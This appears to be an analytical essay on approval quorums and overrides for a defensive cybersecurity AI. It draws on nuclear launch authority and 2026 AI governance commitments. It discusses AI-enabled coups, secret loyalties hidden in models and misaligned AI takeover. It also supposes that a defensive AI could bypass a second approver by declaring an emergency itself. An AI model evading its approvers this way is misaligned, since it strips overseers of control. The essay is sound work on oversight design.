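No set of rules covers every emergency, so most organisations keep a way to bypass their own approval gate. An intruder will choose the easiest route, so if any one of five people can override a 3-of-5 gate, it protects the actions the override covers only as well as a 1-of-5 rule would.

The override should therefore lower the threshold without removing it. For example, two people on duty could act in place of a quorum drawn from different teams. The override should cover a short written list of actions, lapse within hours, and alert every approver when somebody uses it. People who took no part in the decision should review it within a few days. The objections to the Arbitrum freeze are a useful guide, since most were about when the council may act, at whose request, and what it must publish afterwards, which it could have settled beforehand.

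Reviewing an override afterward can deter misuse or correct mistakes, but it can't recover wiped files, so an override for wiping machines is hard to justify once they are in quarantine. An override is easier to justify for an action such as shutting down a hospital's network when patients' records are being encrypted and the approvers can't be reached.

Emergency powers also tend to outlast the emergency. Elem and Talmon cite Israel's state of emergency, renewed repeatedly since 1948. But they also describe StakeWise, a cryptocurrency service whose seven-member emergency group recovered $20.7 million after a theft and then started a vote to give up the powers it had used. A company should at least count its overrides. If staff use one every week, the ordinary gate is too slow for the work, and the company should move some actions down a tier or put another approver on shift.

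### One intrusion, minute by minute

Suppose an intruder's AI agent takes over a laptop in a hospital's accounts department at 2:00 a.m. From 2:10 it captures three more machines a minute, and by 2:17 it is ready to copy the passwords from the domain controller. The defensive AI detects the attack at 2:12, when the intruder controls seven machines. Two of the three approvers on call answer at 2:22 and 2:29, and the third sleeps through the alarm. The second approval comes 17 minutes after detection, which is close to the average wait under a 2-of-3 rule when each person takes an average of 20 minutes to answer.

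The table compares an AI that needs no approval, one that needs a quorum for every action, and one that may quarantine machines on its own but needs a quorum to wipe them.

| Time | No gate | Quorum for everything | Quorum only for wipes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:12 | AI quarantines seven machines and starts wiping them | AI asks to quarantine seven machines | AI quarantines seven machines and asks to wipe them |
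| 2:17 | Intruder is shut out | Intruder has 22 machines and the domain passwords | Intruder is shut out |
| 2:22 | Files on three laptops without backups are gone | First approval; intruder has 37 machines | First approval |
| 2:29 | Wiping is finished | Second approval, for seven of the intruder's 58 machines | Second approval, on condition that a technician first copies the three laptops |
| 3:00 | Staff reinstall the machines | Hospital has lost control of its logins | Technician has copied the laptops; AI wipes all seven |

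Requiring a quorum for everything fails badly here. The approval arrives 17 minutes late and covers only the first seven machines, and by then the intruder may be able to log in as the approvers. The other two arrangements stop the intruder at the same moment. Requiring a quorum only for wipes delays the clean-up by about 45 minutes, while the machines can't do any harm, and saves the files on three laptops.

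The difference is larger if the alarm is false. Suppose the "ransomware" is only a new backup program. Without a gate, the AI starts wiping seven healthy machines at 2:12. With a quorum for wipes, the approvers see in the machines' logs that the installation was authorised. They refuse the request and release the laptops at 2:29, when nobody in accounts is at work to notice the interruption.

The result depends on the AI finding every machine the intruder controls. If it misses one, the intruder still reaches the domain controller at 2:17. The hospital could pre-authorize the AI to cut the accounts department off from that server until nine in the morning, which would inconvenience almost nobody overnight. The wards would need a separate connection, since nurses log in all night.

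It also depends on early detection. If the defensive AI had needed 19 minutes, as the Dutch institute did, the intruder would have had the passwords for two minutes and would control 28 machines. Under the limit of 20 quarantines an hour suggested earlier, the AI could isolate 20 of them and would have to wake somebody about the other eight. The hospital could let the AI exceed the limit while malware is spreading, but the intruder would still have the passwords under any approval rule.

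## Deciding who appoints the approvers

If a hospital's logins also determine who counts as an approver, an intruder who takes them over can appoint accomplices instead of stealing approvals. Anyone else who can edit the approver list, change the number of approvals required or replace the lock's software can get around the approval requirement too.

### The easiest way to change the gate

Suppose a company requires four of five approvers to agree before its AI wipes machines, but any two of its three IT managers can edit the approver list. If an attacker has an independent 1% chance of controlling each of these people, the chance of controlling four approvers is 0.000005%, while the chance of controlling two managers is 0.03%. The attacker is about 6,000 times more likely to succeed through the managers, so the company is effectively protected by a 2-of-3 rule. Changes to the approval rules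 therefore need at least as many approvals as the most dangerous action they protect, from people who are at least as independent of each other.

| What someone controls | What they could do with it | What a change should require |
|---|---|---|
| Approver list | Add accomplices, or remove people who object | The strictest quorum, then a day's delay |
| Number of approvals | Lower it to one, or raise it until nothing passes | The strictest quorum, then a day's delay |
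| Lock's software | Install a version that skips the check | The strictest quorum, signing a hash of the new version |
| Accounts that host the lock | Replace the servers | Separate accounts with separate owners |
| Recovery procedure | Claim that the approvers have lost their keys, and appoint new ones | A larger group than the ordinary quorum, and notice to every approver |

Software is the hardest of these to control because few approvers can read code. Two teams can each build the program from the same source code on their own machines and compare hashes. If the hashes match, neither machine altered the program. Somebody independent still has to read the source code, since both teams would build the same malicious program from malicious source code. Bybit's signers depended on an outside supplier's web page, so that supplier had more influence over the result than any one signer.

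Control of the approver group can also shift without anyone breaking a rule. Suppose one manager fills every vacancy among five approvers, who each stay two years on average. If they leave at random times, the manager will have appointed three of the five after an average of 2 × (1/5 + 1/4 + 1/3) years, or about 19 months. Letting the approvers choose their own successors takes this power from the manager, but a corrupt majority could then keep control indefinitely.

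A better arrangement has different bodies fill different seats, so that nobody can appoint a whole quorum. The company should count each seat as controlled by whoever can ultimately replace the person in it. If the heads of security and operations each fill a seat, but the chief executive can dismiss both, the chief executive indirectly controls two seats.

### One person at the top

American missile crews check that a launch order is genuine, but the president alone decides whether it is justified. The Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* explains that the president may consult any, all or none of the advisers and needs nobody's consent. The defense secretary doesn't confirm the order, contrary to widespread belief. Officers on the call could try to change the president's mind. Blair (2020) writes in *Loose Cannons* that the command system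 was designed to enable a president's order quickly, not to block it.

Major Harold Hering raised this gap in late 1973, while Richard Nixon was president. Hering was training as a Minuteman missile crewman, and he asked how he could know that an order to launch his missiles came "from a sane president". The Air Force took him out of training. He got no answer that satisfied him and requested other duties, but the Air Force moved to discharge him for "failure to demonstrate acceptable qualities of leadership". At his appeal, it argued that a launch officer had no need to know whether an order was lawful. Hering replied that he did need to know, because he was a human being. The board ruled against him, and he left the service in 1975.

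A general later claimed that Hering had put conditions on turning his key. Hering denied it. He said he would have followed a launch order, though with a troubled conscience, and had assumed there were checks on the president.

The Air Force had a reason not to want each crew judging the president's sanity. Officers in a buried capsule know almost nothing about why the president gave the order, and a deterrent that depends on each officer's own judgment would be unreliable. But nobody better placed had that job either. According to second-hand accounts in Just Security's *Repairing and Strengthening Norms of Nuclear Restraint* (2022), Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told military leaders to consult him before carrying out Nixon's orders, particularly nuclear ones. If the accounts are true, Schlesinger appointed himself an approver. That might have prevented a disaster, but a defense secretary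 with worse motives could have blocked a legitimate order in the same way.

A president can also hurriedly hand over the decision to launch. *Right of Launch* (Blair, Philippe and Weiner, 2020) describes a president who orders a small nuclear strike and fears losing contact with the military. The president could release a universal unlock code for all silo and submarine missiles in case commanders need it later. The Pentagon's command centre could then order further strikes without the president's approval. A submarine crew cut off from its commanders could fire its missiles, as could two of the five crews who control a squadron of 50 land-based missiles.

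Taking the code back is slow, because somebody has to carry new codes and equipment to every base and submarine. Blair and colleagues estimate that this often takes a full day for a missile base and possibly weeks for a submarine at sea. A company should therefore measure how long it takes to cancel an approver's authority as well as to grant it.

### Proposals for a second official

Betts and Waxman (2017), in *Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures*, propose that two officials certify any order to use nuclear weapons first. The defense secretary would confirm that the order came from the president, and the attorney general would confirm that it was legal. Either could name a deputy to do it. The requirement would not apply if an enemy had attacked.

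Certifying a president's nuclear launch order is meant to prevent two opposite failures. A president might start a nuclear war without proper thought and the military might comply, or officers might refuse a justified order because they doubted it was genuine or moral. Certification would give officers firm legal grounds to resist an uncertified order and more confidence in a certified one. It would also make it harder for a rogue aide or a hacker to send a false order.

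Other proposals would involve different people. The Arms Control Association lists one that would require agreement between the president, the vice president and the Speaker of the House of Representatives, and another that would only require the president to consult senior advisers. A bill by Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu would prohibit a nuclear first strike unless Congress had declared war and explicitly authorised nuclear use.

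Who can replace these approvers matters as much as how many there are. A president can dismiss the defense secretary and the attorney general and put more compliant people in their place, but can't dismiss the vice president or the Speaker. The Speaker, however, may belong to the opposing party, and giving a member of Congress a vote on a military order raises a harder constitutional question.

Whitlark (2019), in *Should Presidential Command Over Nuclear Launch Have Limitations?*, opposes both the certification plan and the bill on grounds of speed, secrecy, deterrence and constitutional law.

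Speed matters most when missiles are already in the air. Inkstick's *Presidents Do Have Limits on Nuclear Use but Need More* estimates that a president warned of a Russian attack would have about ten minutes to decide. Betts and Waxman's exemption largely answers the objection about delay, since a president who is considering a first strike usually has longer. Whitlark still thinks adding two officials would cause an unwise delay. The exemption is also weak because somebody has to decide whether an attack is really under way. In 1979 a warning computer showed a false Soviet attack, which under the exemption could have removed the need for certification just when it mattered.

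Whitlark argues that adversaries might take more risks or even strike first if they thought a refusal or delay might stop an American launch, and that nervous allies might build their own weapons. Betts and Waxman claim their own plan would have the opposite effect, because a certified order would be more certain to reach the missiles. Neither side can test what an adversary would conclude. Whitlark's argument is much stronger against a vote of Congress, whose 535 members could argue or leak, than against two officials who already work for the president. But the same ties to the president that would make those officials quick and reliable would also make them a weak check.

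The constitutional dispute is over whether Congress's power to declare war lets it limit the president's power as commander in chief. Whitlark notes that courts have been wary of settling such questions, and that presidents have often gone to war without a declaration. Betts and Waxman would prefer the president to adopt certification voluntarily. If Congress had to impose it, they would defend the law as a way to ensure that the president's commands are properly carried out. The Union of Concerned Scientists reported that the Markey–Lieu bill lacked bipartisan support in 2017, when the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee said he saw no legislative solution.

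By contrast, many other nuclear states give an important role to a civilian defence chief or the head of the general staff, according to War on the Rocks, although the details are often unclear. A state can therefore have nuclear weapons and still involve a second official, but the secrecy makes it hard to tell how much these officials could stop.

A company that copied Betts and Waxman's exemption would lose almost all the protection of requiring a second approver. A defensive AI requests its most dangerous actions during attacks, and it usually reports those attacks itself. It could therefore avoid needing a second approver by declaring an emergency.

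### When the whole organisation is captured

Inside approvers protect a company against a dishonest employee or a stolen account. They offer very little protection if the company's leaders want the wrongful action, or if a government or criminal group can force those leaders to cooperate. The leaders can dismiss anyone who refuses, or order the engineers to remove the lock. Adding inside approvers doesn't help, because the same leaders can override all of them. If there is a 0.1% chance that the leaders want the wrongful action or are forced into it, also requiring approval from an outside body with an independent 1% chance of being compromised would reduce this part of the risk to 0.001%.

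Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine the most extreme version of this problem in their 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*. Someone who wants to seize power today needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some may refuse. AI systems that replace them could remove that obstacle. A leader might command a workforce of loyal AIs, hide a secret loyalty in a model that others trust, or keep the most powerful systems for a small group.

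Several of the report's recommendations divide control. AI developers should share powerful capabilities with several independent groups, tell outsiders what their models can do, and audit those models for secret loyalties. Governments should buy military AI from more than one supplier, and no single person should direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup. The report also advises against merging AI development into one central project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks.

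Giving several agencies the same capability does not make them share the decision to use it. If three agencies each have an AI that can disable foreign servers, none has a monopoly, but any one of them can misuse it alone. This is the unilateralist's curse again, and thieves also have three places to steal the system from. Requiring a quorum of the three would prevent one agency from acting alone, but two captured agencies could block the third. Davidson and his co-authors' limit on how many systems one person may direct avoids much of this problem, because each person can still act within a small area.

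Readers commenting on the report's LessWrong post disagreed about how preventing takeovers by people affects the risk of takeovers by AI. One argued that a person attempting an AI-enabled coup would also make it easy for misaligned AI systems to take power, because the plotter would have to trust those systems and couldn't easily use other people to control them. This argument is plausible, but it isn't evidence. If it is right, rules that keep several people in control protect against both kinds of takeover.

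### Approvers from other organisations

An outside vote can restrain a company only if an outsider also enforces it. A company's leaders can always send technicians to wipe its own laptops by hand, so requiring an outside vote for that would delay honest leaders more than dishonest ones. Outside approval is more useful for actions against other people's systems, provided that the mechanism blocking unapproved actions is out of the company's reach, such as with its network provider.

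Each candidate for the outside seat has drawbacks. The company that hosts a hijacked server knows whose server it is and can disconnect it without any hacking, so asking it may make the AI's action unnecessary. But it might be slow to answer or be working with the attacker. The developer of the AI could respond quickly at any hour, but an attacker who compromised it could affect all its customers at once. A government agency may have legal authority that a company lacks, but it might prefer to leave the server running and watch who uses it.

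Suppose five organisations each hold one vote and each has an independent 5% chance of being captured. Under a 4-of-5 rule, there is a 0.003% chance that enough are captured to force an action through, and a 2.3% chance that enough are captured to block one, which takes only two. Under a 3-of-5 rule, both figures are about 0.12%. An attacker who only wants to stop the defence is therefore more likely to succeed under the 4-of-5 rule.

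Honest organisations can also deadlock. Outside approvers will tend to refuse or stay silent, because they may be sued for permitting a mistaken attack but usually lose nothing by refusing a justified request. States' interests conflict more openly. Most United Nations Security Council decisions need nine of fifteen votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members, and in February 2022 Russia vetoed a resolution condemning its invasion of Ukraine.

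Excluding interested parties isn't a complete answer. If the AI's action would disable a server in another country, that country has the best claim to be asked, but it may also be behind the attack.

The companies or states can agree beforehand on what happens when they disagree. Reversible steps on the defender's own network, such as blocking traffic from the hijacked server, should need no outside vote. If the outside approvers haven't reached a decision within an hour, the AI keeps those steps in place and leaves the hijacked server alone. A captured minority of approvers can then protect the attacker's server but can't stop the defender from shielding itself. This is a poor result if the server is attacking people who can't block its traffic, and no voting rule removes that problem.

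Outside approvers also create a risk of leaks, because each one learns what the defender knows and plans. The AI can reduce the damage from a leak by quarantining its own machines before it sends the request. It can also leave out anything the approvers don't need, such as which employee's account the intruder stole.

### What laboratories and governments had promised by late 2026

The commitments that AI companies and governments made in 2026 mostly let outsiders examine models and company practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that evaluators from outside organisations such as METR work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's. They would verify that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess whether models behave as intended. Nolan's *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (2026) reported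 that Anthropic, which Amodei heads, had adopted the proposal on its own. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Sam Altman had made a similar pledge for OpenAI. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by November.

Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, who can see a great deal but don't normally approve each loan. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as writing that the evaluators can check at the level of "nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to. They could therefore discover that a company's approval gate is a sham, but the role he describes gives them no vote on which actions are approved.

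On 29 September President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord has four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that oversees the auditors' reports. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord is voluntary, carries no penalties, names no agency to supervise it and doesn't identify the auditors. Each company therefore appoints the people who check it, much as a president appoints the officials in Betts and Waxman's plan.

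Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the auditors. Her company sells AI assessments, so it would probably benefit from stricter rules about who may do them, but the question is fair.

The government's role was also limited. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a June order for a voluntary scheme under which the government examines the most advanced models before release. In October the president created a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy and report within 120 days, around the beginning of February 2027. The White House also took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help one government warn another about an AI that is attacking its networks, but it wouldn't let either stop the attack.

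Amodei's November essay outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI systems may improve themselves, and a slower pace for the most advanced models. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes another of his proposals, to let a government agency block or withdraw models that pose unacceptable risks. This would give outsiders real power, but only over whole models. If the agency withdrew the model behind a hospital's defensive AI during an attack, it would stop the AI's quarantines as well as its wipes.

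In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi doubts that even Anthropic's standards are good enough for other companies to copy, calling them "woefully inadequate". Voluntary commitments also last only as long as a company's leaders want to keep them, so they offer the least protection when the leaders are the problem.

None of these commitments gives an outsider a vote on a particular action. A company that wants an outside vote has to arrange it by contract. Embedded evaluators would be well suited to vote on changes to the gate, since they know the system and such changes can usually wait a day. They would be less suited to vote on each shutdown or wipe, because they would later have to judge their own decisions. If they take either role, another firm should audit the gate.
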